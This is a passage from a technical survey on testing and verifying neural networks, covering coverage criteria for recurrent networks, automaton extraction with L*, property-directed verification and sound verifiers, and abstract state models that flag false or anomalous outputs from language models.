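| Weighted label and final state | Produce any pair of label and final state, with rare pairs counting more | 2 | 2 |
| DeepStellar, basic state | Visit an abstract state seen in training | 1 | 4 |
| DeepStellar, weighted state | As above, with weights | 1 | 1 |
| DeepStellar, boundary | Visit an abstract state not seen in training | 6 | 3 |
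| DeepStellar, basic transition | Make a transition seen in training | 6 | 4 |
| DeepStellar, weighted transition | As above, with weights | 6 | 4 |

DeepStellar's transition criteria did as well as the best of DeepCover's criteria, but DeepStellar's two criteria for states seen in training did poorly on MNIST. Golshanrad and Faghih describe basic final state coverage as consistently significant, although it failed in four of the ten tests.

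### What the statistical test compares

The results come from the Kolmogorov-Smirnov test, which checks whether two sets of numbers could plausibly come from the same distribution. For every value x, it compares the share of each set that is at most x. The test statistic is the largest gap between these shares:

```
D  =  max over x of |F₁(x) − F₂(x)|
```

Golshanrad and Faghih generated 1,000 test suites of 1,000 altered inputs each. They rotated or zoomed the digits, and they changed the speed or pitch of the recordings or added noise. For each suite, they calculated the network's accuracy on all the inputs and on only those that met a criterion's condition. They then compared the two sets of 1,000 accuracies. If the accuracies on all the inputs lay between 93% and 95%, and those on the selected inputs lay between 80% and 90%, D would be 1.

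A significant result therefore shows that accuracy on the selected inputs is distributed differently from accuracy overall. It does not show that suites with higher coverage contain more errors, because the test does not compare them with lower-coverage suites. Golshanrad and Faghih had calculated coverage and accuracy for every suite, so they could have correlated the two directly.

The test also does not account for the direction of the difference. An input that ends in a familiar cluster with a familiar label is probably easier than average for the network. If so, basic label and final state coverage would select inputs on which the network makes fewer errors, and adding more of them would reveal fewer faults per test.

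Even a random selection can give a significant result, because accuracy varies more in small groups. Suppose a network classifies 95% of inputs correctly and a criterion picks 100 inputs at random from each suite of 1,000. Accuracy has a standard deviation of 0.7 percentage points over the full suites and 2.2 points over the selected inputs. D would be about 0.3, five times the value needed for significance with 1,000 suites. A fair baseline would be random subsets of the same size.

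The results for new final states also raise a question. The published richness and scale imply that training runs ended in 24 of the 25 clusters for the MNIST LSTM and in every cluster for both speech networks. If the tests used these clusters, the criterion had only one cluster left to cover on the MNIST LSTM and none on the speech networks, where it should have selected no inputs. Golshanrad and Faghih do not say whether they used other clusters or counted those added during testing.

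### Predicting errors on single inputs

DeepCover's error predictor gives better evidence that abstract states carry information about failures. Golshanrad and Faghih trained the predictor, a decision tree that asks a series of yes-or-no questions about each run, on runs they had marked as correct or incorrect. With DeepCover's clusters, its AUROC (0.5 is no better than guessing) was between 0.87 and 0.93 on the five networks, compared with 0.79 to 0.87 with DeepStellar's cells.

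Most of the information comes from the end of the run. The share of training runs ending in the same cluster that received the same label as the run being tested accounts for 78% of the total feature importance. If the network labels an image 5 but 98% of the training runs that ended in its cluster were labeled 3, the answer is suspect. The number of training runs in that cluster with the same label contributes another 13%. Transitions not seen in training contribute 5%, and the probability of the whole path contributes less than 1%.

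This result weakens the case for criteria that follow the whole trajectory, at least on these tasks. But it is not surprising that the last hidden state best predicts whether the answer is reliable, because the network computes its answer from that state. The network's own confidence might predict errors just as well, but Golshanrad and Faghih do not report that comparison.

Predicting individual errors also differs from measuring coverage. A coverage score counts a cluster only once, even though the cluster can contain many errors. With 25 clusters, 25 well-chosen inputs could cover every final state, and most suites of 1,000 inputs would probably have almost the same score.

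### Testing a criterion against faults

In their 2025 survey of coverage-guided testing, Guo and colleagues still list the correlation between structural coverage and testing objectives as an open problem. They also call for standard benchmarks, because studies differ so much in their datasets, networks and measures of success.

*Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* rejects coverage as a stand-in for the ability to reveal faults, but defends dividing a network's values into regions. With fixed regions, adding a test can never lower coverage, whereas a continuous measure such as variance can fall. If two tests give a neuron the values 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with the values 5 and −5 reduces it to 62.5.

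The same paper recommends judging coverage criteria by real faults or, until there is a good collection of these, by faults that researchers insert deliberately. In its small experiment, a tool created 101 faulty versions of a CIFAR-10 classifier by imitating common developer mistakes. The standard test images exposed 44 of them, and slightly altered images that did not change the original network's predictions exposed 46. Inputs that cause no errors in one network can therefore reveal faults in another version of it, and a count of adversarial samples would miss this.

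It also recommends comparing nested suites, where each contains all the tests in the one before. This design needs a baseline, because adding tests can never lower coverage or the number of exposed faults, so the two would tend to rise together even if the criterion were useless. For a recurrent network, a tester could build two suites of equal size, one from tests that reach new words or transitions and the other from tests chosen at random, and see which exposes more of the inserted faults.

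### Checking fidelity first

Before using abstract states to measure coverage, a tester can check how often a model built from them gives the same answer as the network. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2023) did this for *DeepSeer*, a tool that helps developers understand and debug recurrent networks. They reduced each hidden state to 20 principal components and grouped the results into 40 clusters with a Gaussian mixture model.

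| Task | Classes | Agreement on training data | Agreement on test data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments | 2 | 99.88% | 99.88% |
| Insincere questions on Quora | 2 | 97.30% | 97.04% |
| News topics | 4 | 86.28% | 85.59% |

These figures also need a baseline. About 92% of the toxicity training data belongs to one class, so a model that always chose that class would probably agree with the network around 92% of the time. The news result is lower, but agreement by chance is much less likely with four topics.

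Agreement levelled off at about 40 clusters on all three tasks. One can therefore choose the number of abstract states by adding more until agreement on held-out data stops improving. Unlike goodness, this rule does not depend on an exponent. It finds the smallest set of states that preserves the network's answers, but that set may still be too coarse for a useful coverage score.

High overall agreement can also hide disagreement on misclassified inputs, which matter most to a tester. The Quora network misclassifies 10.9% of its test questions, and the abstract model disagrees with the network on 3.0%. If all the disagreements fell on misclassified questions, the model would misrepresent 27% of the network's errors. On news topics, the disagreements outnumber the errors, so the model could in principle misrepresent every error. The tester should therefore calculate agreement separately for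 misclassified inputs.

Neither purity nor Wang and colleagues' measure tests the machine's transitions, because both assign clusters using the network's own hidden states. The clusters could predict every answer correctly even if the machine's transitions led to the wrong next cluster. To check the transitions, the tester can start the machine in the network's initial cluster, let it follow its own transitions on new inputs, and count how often its final answer matches the network's.

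## Verifying a network through an extracted automaton

A test suite can reach full temporal coverage on a network that still makes errors. When inputs are continuous, as images are, infinitely many trajectories can share one word, and a single test covers that word. The network may give the right answer for that test and wrong answers for other inputs with the same word.

Huang and colleagues call temporal coverage "a necessary, but insufficient, approach for verification". They represent an LSTM's behaviour on one input as three curves, one for each gate. A complete verifier must decide whether any possible combination of curves leads to a wrong answer, whereas temporal coverage explores only one kind of curve, in coarse steps. They suggest that covering all the gates together might amount to complete verification.

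Testing every word is not sufficient to verify a network, even if the tests cover all the gates. Three symbols and five segments give 243³, or about 14 million, combinations of words, and each combination stands for infinitely many trajectories. Testing every word is probably not necessary either. Xie and Alanwar's interval proof needs no test runs, and some words may be unreachable, so a network can be correct even if no test suite could cover every word. A verifier must account for every trajectory the network can produce, but it doesn't need an example of each word.

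One way to account for every trajectory is to find an automaton that matches the network exactly. Standard algorithms can then quickly check the automaton instead of the network. It is difficult to find such an automaton and to know that it matches.

### Learning an automaton from queries

Dana Angluin's algorithm L*, published in 1987, learns an automaton for an unknown language from two kinds of query. In a membership query, the learner submits a string and finds out whether it belongs to the language. In an equivalence query, the learner submits an automaton and receives either confirmation or a counterexample, a string that the automaton misclassifies.

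L* relies on the Myhill-Nerode theorem. As Marzouk explains, the theorem groups two strings together if every continuation gives the same result for both. A language is regular exactly when there are finitely many groups, and each group is one state of the smallest automaton.

Take the language of strings with an even number of 1s. L* learns it as follows:

1. It submits the empty string, which belongs to the language. This gives an accepting start state.
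2. It submits 0, which belongs, and 1, which does not. The start state accepts, so 1 must lead to a different state.
3. It submits 10, which does not belong, and 11, which does. Reading a 0 therefore seems to leave the state unchanged, and reading a 1 seems to switch it.
4. Both states now have a transition for each symbol, so L* submits the two-state automaton in an equivalence query. The automaton is correct, and the algorithm stops.

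Now suppose the network is defective and accepts only strings with no 1s or exactly two. It gives the same five answers, so L* proposes the same automaton. This time the equivalence query should return a counterexample such as 1111, which the automaton accepts and the network rejects. The automaton puts 11 and the empty string in the same state, but appending 11 to each gives 1111, which the network rejects, and 11, which it accepts, so L* separates them. Another counterexample leads L* to the correct four states, for zero, one, two, and three or more 1s.

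If the language is regular and every answer is correct, L* always finds the smallest automaton for it, in a number of steps polynomial in the number of states and the length of the longest counterexample. Running the network on a string answers a membership query, but an equivalence query cannot be answered this way because nobody can run the network on every string.

### Splitting regions only when necessary

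Weiss and colleagues approximate the equivalence query by comparing the proposed automaton with a partition of the network's hidden-state space. Unlike a fixed grid, the partition starts with a single region and grows only when the comparison requires it:

1. Run short strings through the network and the automaton in parallel, starting with the empty string. For each region, record the automaton state that its strings reach. Extend only the string that reached the region first.
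2. If the network and the automaton classify a string differently, return it to L* as a counterexample.
3. If strings in one region reach two different automaton states, find a continuation that the automaton accepts from one of those states and rejects from the other. Add it to the strings and run the network on the results.
4. If the network disagrees with the automaton on any of the extended strings, return that string as a counterexample.
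5. If the network agrees on all of them, it really does treat the hidden states differently. Split the region between them and start the comparison again.
6. Accept the automaton if the search ends without a conflict.

Each split adds one region, so the number of regions does not depend on the number of hidden units. A support vector machine, a classifier that finds the boundary with the widest margin, places each split. Every counterexample is a string for which the network and the automaton give different outputs.

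The search can still accept a wrong automaton. In the defective network, suppose one split has separated the hidden state after the empty string from the one after 1. If the hidden state after 11 falls in the same region as the one after the empty string, the search finds no conflict and does not extend 11, so it never tries 1111. To make such mistakes less likely, Weiss and colleagues make the first split much finer, halving the space along each of the ten coordinates in which the conflicting states differ most. This gives up to 1,024 regions.

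Weiss and colleagues note that agreement between the automaton and the partition does not guarantee that either matches the network. The search wrongly accepted a two-state automaton for one LSTM that they had trained on a five-state language. The automata for this network and two others agreed with their networks on an average of 93.5% of strings of length 1,000. If the other two agreed on every string, the two-state automaton agreed on only about 80%.

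### The errors that extraction revealed

The method worked well on networks that had learned simple regular languages. Weiss and colleagues trained a GRU with two layers of 100 units on each Tomita grammar and extracted the correct automaton from each network in under two seconds. They also trained nine GRUs on random ten-state languages. Eight of the extracted automata had 10 or 11 states and one had 155. On strings of length 1,000, the automata agreed with their networks about 99.9% of the time.

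Balanced parentheses are harder because no finite automaton can track unlimited nesting. Each counterexample let L* extend its automaton by roughly one level. After 400 seconds, the automaton for a GRU handled parentheses nested eight deep and agreed with the network on 99.98% of the training strings. When Weiss and colleagues answered equivalence queries by random sampling instead, the automaton reached a depth of two and agreed on 87%. Their own search also found an unbalanced string that the GRU accepted, although the network had classified all of its roughly 44,700 training strings correctly.

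Three other networks had perfect scores on both their training strings and 2,000 test strings. All three accepted invalid strings:

| Network and language | An invalid string it accepted | Time to find that string | Last automaton within 400 seconds |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, simple email addresses | 25.net | 1.6 seconds | 134 states |
| LSTM, the digits 1 to 5 in order, with letters between them | aca11 | 85 seconds | 118 states |
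| GRU, lists in a simple data format | [S, | 8.6 seconds | 441 states |

Stopping the search too early can make a faulty network appear correct. On the digits network, L* had proposed the correct automaton for the intended language after 9.5 seconds, but finding aca11, an invalid string that the network accepted, took another 85 seconds of comparison. Later queries found four more such strings.

The email automaton is a poor surrogate, since its accuracy on the training strings was close to chance. The errors found during extraction are still real, because running the network confirmed each one. Extraction can therefore find bugs even when it never produces an accurate automaton.

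### Checking the automaton against a specification

Weiss and colleagues try to describe the whole network, including behaviour that may not matter to the user. In *Property-Directed Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks*, Khmelnitsky, Neider and colleagues (2020) instead use a specification to guide the extraction. The specification is an automaton that accepts every string the network is allowed to accept. One example requires every opening tag in a document to be followed eventually by a matching closing tag. A violation is a string that the network accepts and the specification rejects. To look for wrongly rejected strings instead, the user can reverse the network's answers and use a specification that accepts every string except those the network must accept.

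The procedure adds a check between L*'s proposal and the equivalence query:

1. Let L* query the network until it proposes an automaton, the surrogate.
2. Check whether the surrogate accepts any string that the specification rejects. For two finite automata, a standard algorithm answers this exactly.
3. If there is such a string, run the network on it. If the network accepts it too, report a violation.
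4. If the network rejects it, the surrogate is wrong about that string. Return it to L* as a counterexample and go back to step 1.
5. If the surrogate meets the specification, test random strings for any that the network accepts and the surrogate rejects. If one turns up, return it to L* and go back to step 1. Otherwise, report "Property satisfied".

Early surrogates are small and often inaccurate, but they can still yield a string that exposes a real violation. The procedure may finish long before the surrogate resembles the network, or it may never finish.

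### What sampling can guarantee

A reported violation is certain, because the network has accepted a string that the specification forbids. "Property satisfied" is a statistical result, meaning that, with confidence of at least 1 − γ, a random string has a probability below ε of violating the specification. The surrogate accepts nothing that the specification forbids, so every violation is a string that the network accepts and the surrogate rejects. The sampling in step 5 bounds the probability of such strings.

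For the equivalence check that follows n earlier ones, Khmelnitsky and colleagues use this number of random strings:

```
N  =  (1/ε) · ( ln(1/γ) + (n + 1) · ln 2 )
```

If the disagreements had a probability of at least ε, then N independent samples would miss them all with probability at most (1 − ε)^N, which is at most γ/2^(n+1). Over all the checks, these probabilities add up to at most γ. Khmelnitsky and colleagues set both ε and γ to 0.0005, so the first check needs about 16,600 strings.

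The guarantee depends on how the random strings are generated. Khmelnitsky and colleagues pick each symbol at random and stop after each one with a fixed probability. If that probability were 0.1, strings of 73 or more symbols would make up less than 0.05% of the samples. A network could violate the specification on every string that long and still satisfy the guarantee.

Rare patterns cause the same problem at short lengths. The email network has an alphabet of 38 characters, so only about one random string in two million ends in ".net". Even if the network accepted every such string, random sampling would probably miss the error. To test realistic emails, a tester would have to sample from a distribution that resembles them, and the guarantee would then apply to that distribution.

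### How well property-directed verification worked

Khmelnitsky and colleagues trained LSTMs on 30 random languages whose automata had up to 30 states and five symbols. They made 138 specifications by turning some rejecting states of the original automata into accepting ones, so that each specification allowed more strings than the original language. They compared their procedure with random sampling alone and with extracting an automaton and then checking it. Each method had ten minutes.

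| Method | Specifications with a violation found | Average time | Average length of violating string | Average number of queries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random sampling | 122 | 92 seconds | 111 | 286,063 |
| Extract first, then check | 30 | 444 seconds | 7 | 3,701,916 |
| Property-directed | 109 | 21 seconds | 11 | 28,318 |

Property-directed verification was the fastest and needed far fewer queries, but random sampling found violations for 13 more specifications, so the property-directed procedure must have missed at least 13 real violations. If its average time of 21 seconds includes timeouts, at most four runs reached the ten-minute limit, and the procedure reported "Property satisfied" for at least nine specifications that the network violated. This is consistent with the guarantee, which allows rare violations, but such a result is much weaker than a proof.

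Unlike random sampling, the surrogate can turn one violation into a family of them through a loop. In one case, the network wrongly accepted abcee, and the surrogate had a loop for abce. The network also wrongly accepted the strings with abce repeated up to 100 times before the final e. Khmelnitsky and colleagues call this a "faulty flow". They counted a loop as one if more than 20 of the 100 repetitions were also violations, and found one for 81 of the 109 violations.

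They also trained seven LSTMs to recognise chains of people through whom an infection could spread, using records of real contacts. The specification accepted any chain in which each neighbouring pair had met at some time, whatever the order of the meetings. All seven networks violated it, despite an average accuracy of 99% on test data. Property-directed verification took 0.41 seconds on average to find a violation, and random sampling took 0.48. Its advantage was clearer violations, all of them pairs of people who had never met, whereas those from random sampling averaged 13 people. The training chains had 5 to 15 people, however, so none was as short as these pairs.

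### Testing robustness with an automaton as the oracle

An automaton can also determine whether a small change to a string alters the correct answer, so a robustness test doesn't have to assume that it doesn't. In *Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks Through Rule Extraction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2018) took strings of 200 symbols that a network classified correctly and inserted, deleted or replaced one symbol. They used the true automaton of a Tomita grammar to discard edits that changed the correct answer. A string counted as robust if no remaining edit changed the network's answer.

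They used grammars 3, 4 and 7, because in the other four almost any edit makes a valid string invalid. For each grammar, they sampled 100 valid and 100 invalid strings in each of 30 trials. The table shows the share of valid strings that were robust.

| Network | Grammar 3 | Grammar 4 | Grammar 7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Second-order | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Multiplicative integration | 100% | 100% | 100% |
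| Simple (Elman) | 4% | 100% | 99% |
| GRU | 100% | 100% | 99% |
| LSTM | 100% | 100% | 98% |

A network with multiplicative integration multiplies the contributions of the input and the previous hidden state, much as a second-order network does. The simple network seems to have failed on grammar 3 because the strings were much longer than those it had trained on.

A string of 200 binary symbols has only about 600 neighbours one edit away, so a program can check them all. A result of 100% therefore proves robustness to one edit for the sampled strings, but not for the other valid strings, which are far too numerous to check.

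Wang and colleagues propose using an extracted automaton as the oracle when the true one is unknown. This is riskier than using the true automaton, because the extracted one reproduces the network's errors if it matches the network closely and introduces new errors if it doesn't. On grammars 5 and 6, they extracted correct automata only from the second-order and multiplicative networks. In another experiment, they trained networks on data containing four mislabelled strings. The automata extracted from the multiplicative network agreed with it on 98% of test strings for grammar 3, 69% for grammar 4 and 40% for grammar 7. Using more clusters improved the agreement.

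### Automata for numerical inputs

L* needs a finite alphabet because it tries every symbol from every state. Sensor readings and word embeddings take continuous values, so they have no finite alphabet. Slimi, Le Gall and Lemesle (2025), in *Passive Learning of Lattice Automata from Recurrent Neural Networks*, label transitions with intervals instead of symbols. For inputs with several coordinates, each label is a box with one interval per coordinate. A lattice here is a collection of such boxes, ordered by containment.

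Their method learns from recorded runs and makes no further queries:

1. Divide the possible inputs into a few classes, such as negative and non-negative numbers.
2. Build a tree from the recorded runs. Runs share a branch as long as their inputs belong to the same classes, and the label on the branch is the smallest interval that contains those inputs.
3. Give each state of the tree the smallest box that contains the hidden states recorded there.
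4. Merge two states if both accept or both reject and the centres of their boxes point in nearly the same direction from the origin. When merging makes two transitions of the same class coincide, replace them with one interval that covers both.

In one example, four runs begin with 1.4, 3.39, 1.9 and 2.3. All four values are positive, so the runs share a single first transition in the tree, labelled [1.4, 3.39]. This transition also allows 2.0, which none of the four runs begins with. If two runs go through the same classes but the network gives them different answers, the classes are too broad and the user has to divide them further.

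The finished automaton accepts every recorded run that the network accepted, so it over-approximates the recorded behaviour. It may not over-approximate the network itself because, as Slimi and colleagues point out, it can reject strings the network accepts if there were too few runs. A proof that the automaton never accepts a forbidden string carries over to the network only if the automaton accepts everything the network accepts.

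They first tested the method on simple recurrent networks trained on the seven Tomita grammars. Extraction took a few seconds, and the automata matched the networks on all the test strings. The automata had between one and four states, the same as the smallest automata for the grammars, not counting the rejecting state that some of them need. The published figures replace those of an earlier workshop version, in which Slimi and colleagues found programming errors.

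To test continuous data, Slimi and colleagues replaced one symbol with numbers from −10 up to but not including 0, and the other with numbers from 0 to 10. In the new version of grammar 1, for example, every number must lie between 0 and 10. All seven networks were perfectly accurate, and the automata were the same sizes as before and again agreed completely with the networks. This confirms that the method can handle numbers, but the task is easy because only the sign of each number matters. Dividing the inputs at zero turns every language back into the original grammar. Real data seldom have such an obvious boundary. Slimi and colleagues leave practical tasks such as time-series forecasting to future work.

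Some numerical patterns cannot be described by any fixed set of intervals. For example, a rising trend in prices depends on whether each peak is higher than the one before. In *Synthesis and Verification of Register Automata over Data Sequences*, Hong, Jiang and colleagues (2025) use automata that can store a few earlier values and compare new ones with them. Their algorithm decides exactly whether a small change to a sequence can alter the automaton's output. If it can, they run the network on the changed sequence, and the failure is real if the network's output changes too. If no such change exists, the conclusion holds for the network only statistically, as in property-directed verification.

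### Bounding the network directly

Sound verifiers avoid this gap because they calculate with the network's own weights, so whatever they prove is true of the network itself. The simplest approach is to unroll the network over T steps and use a verifier for ordinary feed-forward networks. For a network with n recurrent units, this adds (T − 1) · n neurons, and verification time can grow exponentially with the number of neurons.

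Jacoby, Barrett and Katz (2020), in *Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks using Invariant Inference*, avoid unrolling by finding an invariant. An invariant is a statement that is true at the start and remains true after every step. Their example has one recurrent unit, which adds each input to its previous value and replaces any negative result with zero (the ReLU function). The inputs lie between −3 and 3, and the goal is to prove that the output stays below 16 for five steps:

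```
Invariant:     h_(t-1) ≤ 3(t − 1)
At the start:  h_0 = 0
After a step:  h_t = max(0, h_(t-1) + x_t) ≤ 3(t − 1) + 3 = 3t
Conclusion:    h_t ≤ 15 for every t up to 5
```

The verifier replaces the remembered value with an ordinary input that may take any value the invariant allows, and adds one neuron for the time step. The resulting network is one neuron larger than the original, however many steps the proof covers. The proof is limited to five steps because six inputs of 3 would bring the output to 18.

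A true invariant can be too weak. The bound 4(t − 1) also holds at every step, but it allows a remembered value of 16 at step five and hence an output of 19. The verifier would find a violation that no real input can cause and would have to search for a tighter invariant. Jacoby and colleagues report that their method was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling on speaker-recognition networks. Their method covers only plain ReLU networks, and they leave LSTMs to future work.

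Abstraction refinement reduces the same kind of looseness by splitting ranges, as in the robustness example at the start of the report. Splitting every neuron at every step would create far too many cases, so Lin and Hong estimate how much each hidden state contributes to the property and split only at the most important time steps, working from earlier to later. Splitting a ReLU's input range at zero makes the calculation exact, because ReLU is a straight line on each side. For smooth functions such as tanh, splitting tightens the bounds, but they stay approximate. On image and pen-stroke data, the method proved robustness more often with splitting than without it, but needed more computation.

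The violations that automaton extraction reports are real, but it cannot prove that none remain. A sound verifier can, although the network may still be correct when a proof fails. Property-directed verification can check a rule about the order of symbols in strings of any length, while most sound verifiers check numerical bounds for a fixed number of steps. Hong and colleagues point out that a verifier with a fixed input length can miss failures that involve inserting or deleting an element.

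### The limits of checking exact agreement

*Distance and Equivalence between Finite State Machines and Recurrent Neural Networks* (Marzouk and de la Higuera, 2020) proves that equivalence with a probabilistic automaton is undecidable for one class of recurrent networks, which means that no algorithm can answer every such equivalence query correctly. The class consists of language models that give each string a numerical weight and use ReLU units with unlimited precision.

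The proof uses the fact that such a network can simulate any computer program. Marzouk and de la Higuera construct a network that simulates a given program and gives a string of n a's the weight 1/2^(n+1) while the program is running. A one-state automaton gives a string of n a's that weight for every n. The network's weights change if the program stops, so the network and the automaton are equivalent only if the program never stops. An algorithm that could decide equivalence could therefore decide whether any given program eventually stops, which is impossible.

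If such a network accepts every string whose weight reaches a chosen threshold, no algorithm can always decide whether it accepts at least one string from a given regular language. Property-directed verification tries to answer this question when that language is the set of forbidden strings.

Computers store numbers with limited precision, so a real network has finitely many hidden states and an exhaustive comparison would eventually finish. But the comparison is usually impractical, because even 100 hidden units with 32 bits each allow up to 2^3200 states.

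Restricting the length of the strings also makes the problem decidable but not easy. For ReLU networks with unlimited precision, Marzouk and de la Higuera show that checking equivalence up to a given length is at least as hard as any problem solvable in exponential time, even if the automaton is deterministic. They also show that it is NP-hard to decide whether the network and a probabilistic automaton ever differ by more than a chosen amount on strings up to a given length, so no known algorithm solves every case efficiently. This second result extends to LSTMs, GRUs and networks with limited precision. However, the network in its proof has no memory, and all the difficulty comes from the automaton's branching paths. The result therefore does not settle how hard it is to compare a limited-precision network with a deterministic automaton of the kind that L* produces.

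## Testing state abstractions of transformers

Most current language models are transformers, and nobody can yet extract exact automata from practical ones. *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026) gives a formal reduction from transformers that generate text to weighted automata, which assign a number to each string instead of accepting or rejecting it. It also describes a computational barrier that makes this kind of verification infeasible for practical models. Most work on transformers therefore uses approximate state models, built much like DeepStellar's.

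At each layer, a transformer computes a vector called an activation for every token (a word or part of a word), rather than updating a single hidden state as a recurrent network does. Attention lets each activation draw on those of all earlier tokens at the layer below, so the number of activations available to the network grows with the text. To get a trajectory, researchers choose a layer and cluster its activations, one per token. Unlike a recurrent network's hidden state, an activation at one layer does not determine the next one even when the next token is known, because the next activation can also depend directly on earlier tokens. A chain of these activations can therefore lose information even before clustering.

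### State models that flag faulty output

Llama-7b, a language model with 32 layers, produces 131,072 activation values for each token. Song, Xie and colleagues (2023), in *LUNA*, reduced such activations with principal component analysis and divided the results in two ways:

- **Grid:** 3, 5 or 10 coordinates, each cut into 5, 10 or 15 intervals.
- **Clusters:** 512, 1,024 or 2,048 coordinates, with 200, 400 or 600 clusters.

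They then fitted either a Markov chain or a hidden Markov model, which is a Markov chain whose states an observer cannot see. Each hidden state produces visible symbols, here the cells or clusters, with fixed probabilities. These choices and a few others gave 180 settings.

To detect false answers, Song and colleagues gave each abstract state a truthfulness score, the average truthfulness of the training answers that passed through it. They scored a new answer by averaging the scores of the states it visited. To detect altered inputs, they averaged the transition probabilities along the run, assuming that unfamiliar inputs cause rare transitions. The table gives seven of their ten results.

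| What the detector looks for | Language model | Settings with a significant difference | Mean AUROC | Best AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentences in an unusual style | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.55 | 0.65 |
| Sentences in an unusual style | Llama2-7b | 50% | 0.63 | 0.85 |
| Adversarial text | Alpaca-7b | 51% | 0.59 | 0.83 |
| Adversarial text | Llama2-7b | 51% | 0.62 | 0.80 |
| False answers (TruthfulQA questions) | Alpaca-7b | 20% | 0.67 | 0.71 |
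| False answers (TruthfulQA questions) | Llama2-7b | 33% | 0.64 | 0.69 |
| Faulty programs (HumanEval tasks) | CodeLlama-13b | 64% | 0.69 | 0.90 |

The means cover only the settings that showed a significant difference between normal and abnormal runs, so the average over all 180 is probably lower. The best scores are also optimistic, because a tester who has to choose a setting before seeing the results should expect a score closer to the mean. HumanEval has only 164 tasks, so chance could also affect which setting came first. Song and colleagues found that one measure, how precisely the abstract states reproduced the truthfulness or familiarity scores, consistently went with a high AUROC. A tester therefore needs scored examples to choose the partition.

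Zhu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *PoLLMgraph*, concentrated on false answers. By default, they kept 1,024 principal components and used 250 abstract states. In their simpler version, they fitted one Markov chain to true answers and another to false ones, then asked which chain made a new answer's states more likely:

```
P(y | o_1 … o_n)  ∝  P(y) · P(o_1 | y) · P(o_2 | o_1, y) · … · P(o_n | o_(n-1), y)
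```

Here y is "true" or "false", o_t is the abstract state at token t, and ∝ means that the two results must be scaled to add up to 1. Suppose there are two abstract states, A and B. The chain for true answers stays in A with probability 0.9, and the chain for false answers with probability 0.6. If both chains start in A, the run A, A, A, B has probability 0.9 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.081 under the first and 0.6 × 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.144 under the second. If true and false answers are equally common, the answer is false with probability 0.144/(0.081 + 0.144), or 64%.

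The other version adds a hidden Markov model with 100 unseen states, and it did much better. On TruthfulQA, its AUROC was between 0.83 and 0.88 for four language models, against 0.71 to 0.73 for Markov chains on clusters. The earlier methods in the main comparison scored at most 0.67, but in a further test another one, which examines only the generated text, scored 0.69 to 0.76. On a second set of questions, HaluEval, it scored 0.71 to 0.75. Zhu and colleagues credit the use of transitions over time. But to compute the final score, they assume that each unseen state depends only on whether the answer is true, and not on the state before it. The formula then reduces to this:

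```
P(y | o_1 … o_n)  ∝  P(y) · product over t of [ Σ_s P(s | y) · P(o_t | s) ]
```

The score is a product, so it depends only on which abstract states appear in an answer and how often, not on their order. Transitions still affect how the method fits the unseen states. The plain Markov chain, which does use the order of the abstract states, was less accurate. In *LUNA*, however, the five best settings for every task were plain Markov chains, so these experiments do not establish which kind of model suits language models better.

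PoLLMgraph's advantage comes partly from needing few labels. With labels for 10% of the TruthfulQA data (82 examples), it reached an AUROC of 0.85 on one model, while a small neural network trained on the last token's activation reached 0.67. With labels for 75%, the scores were 0.89 and 0.84. PoLLMgraph's AUROC fell to about 0.7 when Zhu and colleagues trained it on some categories of question and tested it on others.

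### Recovering states that are known in advance

Neither experiment shows whether the clusters correspond to anything real, because nobody knows what the true states of a language model would be. *Markovian Circuit Tracing* (Abdullah X, 2026) avoids this problem by training small transformers on sequences from hidden Markov models with four states and six visible symbols. Abdullah X first posted the paper in May 2026 and later replaced its design and main results.

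All the main experiments use the same transition probabilities between the four true states:

| From | To 1 | To 2 | To 3 | To 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 4 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |

The three regimes differ in how much the symbols reveal about the state. In the easy regime, state 1 produces its most common symbol with probability 0.78. In the medium regime, that probability is 0.45, and a second symbol has probability 0.35. In the hard regime, no symbol has a probability above 0.25 in any state.

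X trained five networks per regime, each with two layers and activations of 64 numbers, to predict the next symbol. All 15 came close to the best prediction that the visible symbols allow. He then tested the state abstraction as follows:

1. Record activations at one point in the network for 480 new sequences, and group them into four clusters with k-means.
2. Match each cluster to a true state, using the known states of these sequences.
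3. Freeze the clusters and use them to label 160 further sequences.
4. Count the moves between clusters to get a recovered transition table, and compare it with the true one.

The comparison uses the Kullback-Leibler divergence, which measures how far a distribution Q is from a reference distribution P:

```
D(P ‖ Q)  =  Σ_j  P_j · ln(P_j / Q_j)
```

It is 0 when the two are identical and grows as Q gives too little probability to outcomes that are common under P. The first row of the true table is (0.70, 0.20, 0.10, 0). If the recovered row is (0.60, 0.20, 0.15, 0.05), the divergence is 0.7 × ln(0.7/0.6) + 0.2 × ln 1 + 0.1 × ln(0.1/0.15), or 0.067. X averages this over the four rows. A recovered table with 0.25 in every position would contain no information about the transitions and would score 0.367.

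| Regime | Trained | Untrained | Shuffled labels | Random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 0.114 | 0.120 | 0.379 | 0.359 |
| Medium | 0.221 | 0.271 | 0.355 | 0.359 |
| Hard | 0.360 | 0.350 | 0.367 | 0.359 |

In the easy regime, the trained networks recover most of the transition structure and clearly outperform the shuffled control, which keeps the cluster labels but puts them in random order. This is not evidence that training created the states, because a network with random weights does almost as well. The difference of 0.006 is well within the variation between the five runs (p = 0.32).

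A likely reason is that the latest symbol nearly identifies the state in the easy regime. An untrained network's activations still depend on that symbol, so clustering them can recover much of the state sequence. Kolen showed in the 1990s that untrained recurrent networks produce meaningful clusters for a similar reason.

The medium regime gives better evidence of learning. Training lowered the divergence by 0.049 on average (p = 0.0086), but the untrained networks account for nearly two thirds of the improvement over shuffled labels. In the hard regime, neither kind of network does better than random labels.

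X also clustered the last four symbols directly, without any network, and got much worse results, between 0.78 and 1.03. K-means did not group these symbols usefully, although they contained the relevant information. A linear formula applied to them estimated the probabilities of the true states at least as well as one applied to the trained activations. The symbols also shift by one position at each step, which may create artificial transitions between clusters. Clustering by the latest symbol alone would have been a fairer baseline.

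### Swapping activations and forcing states

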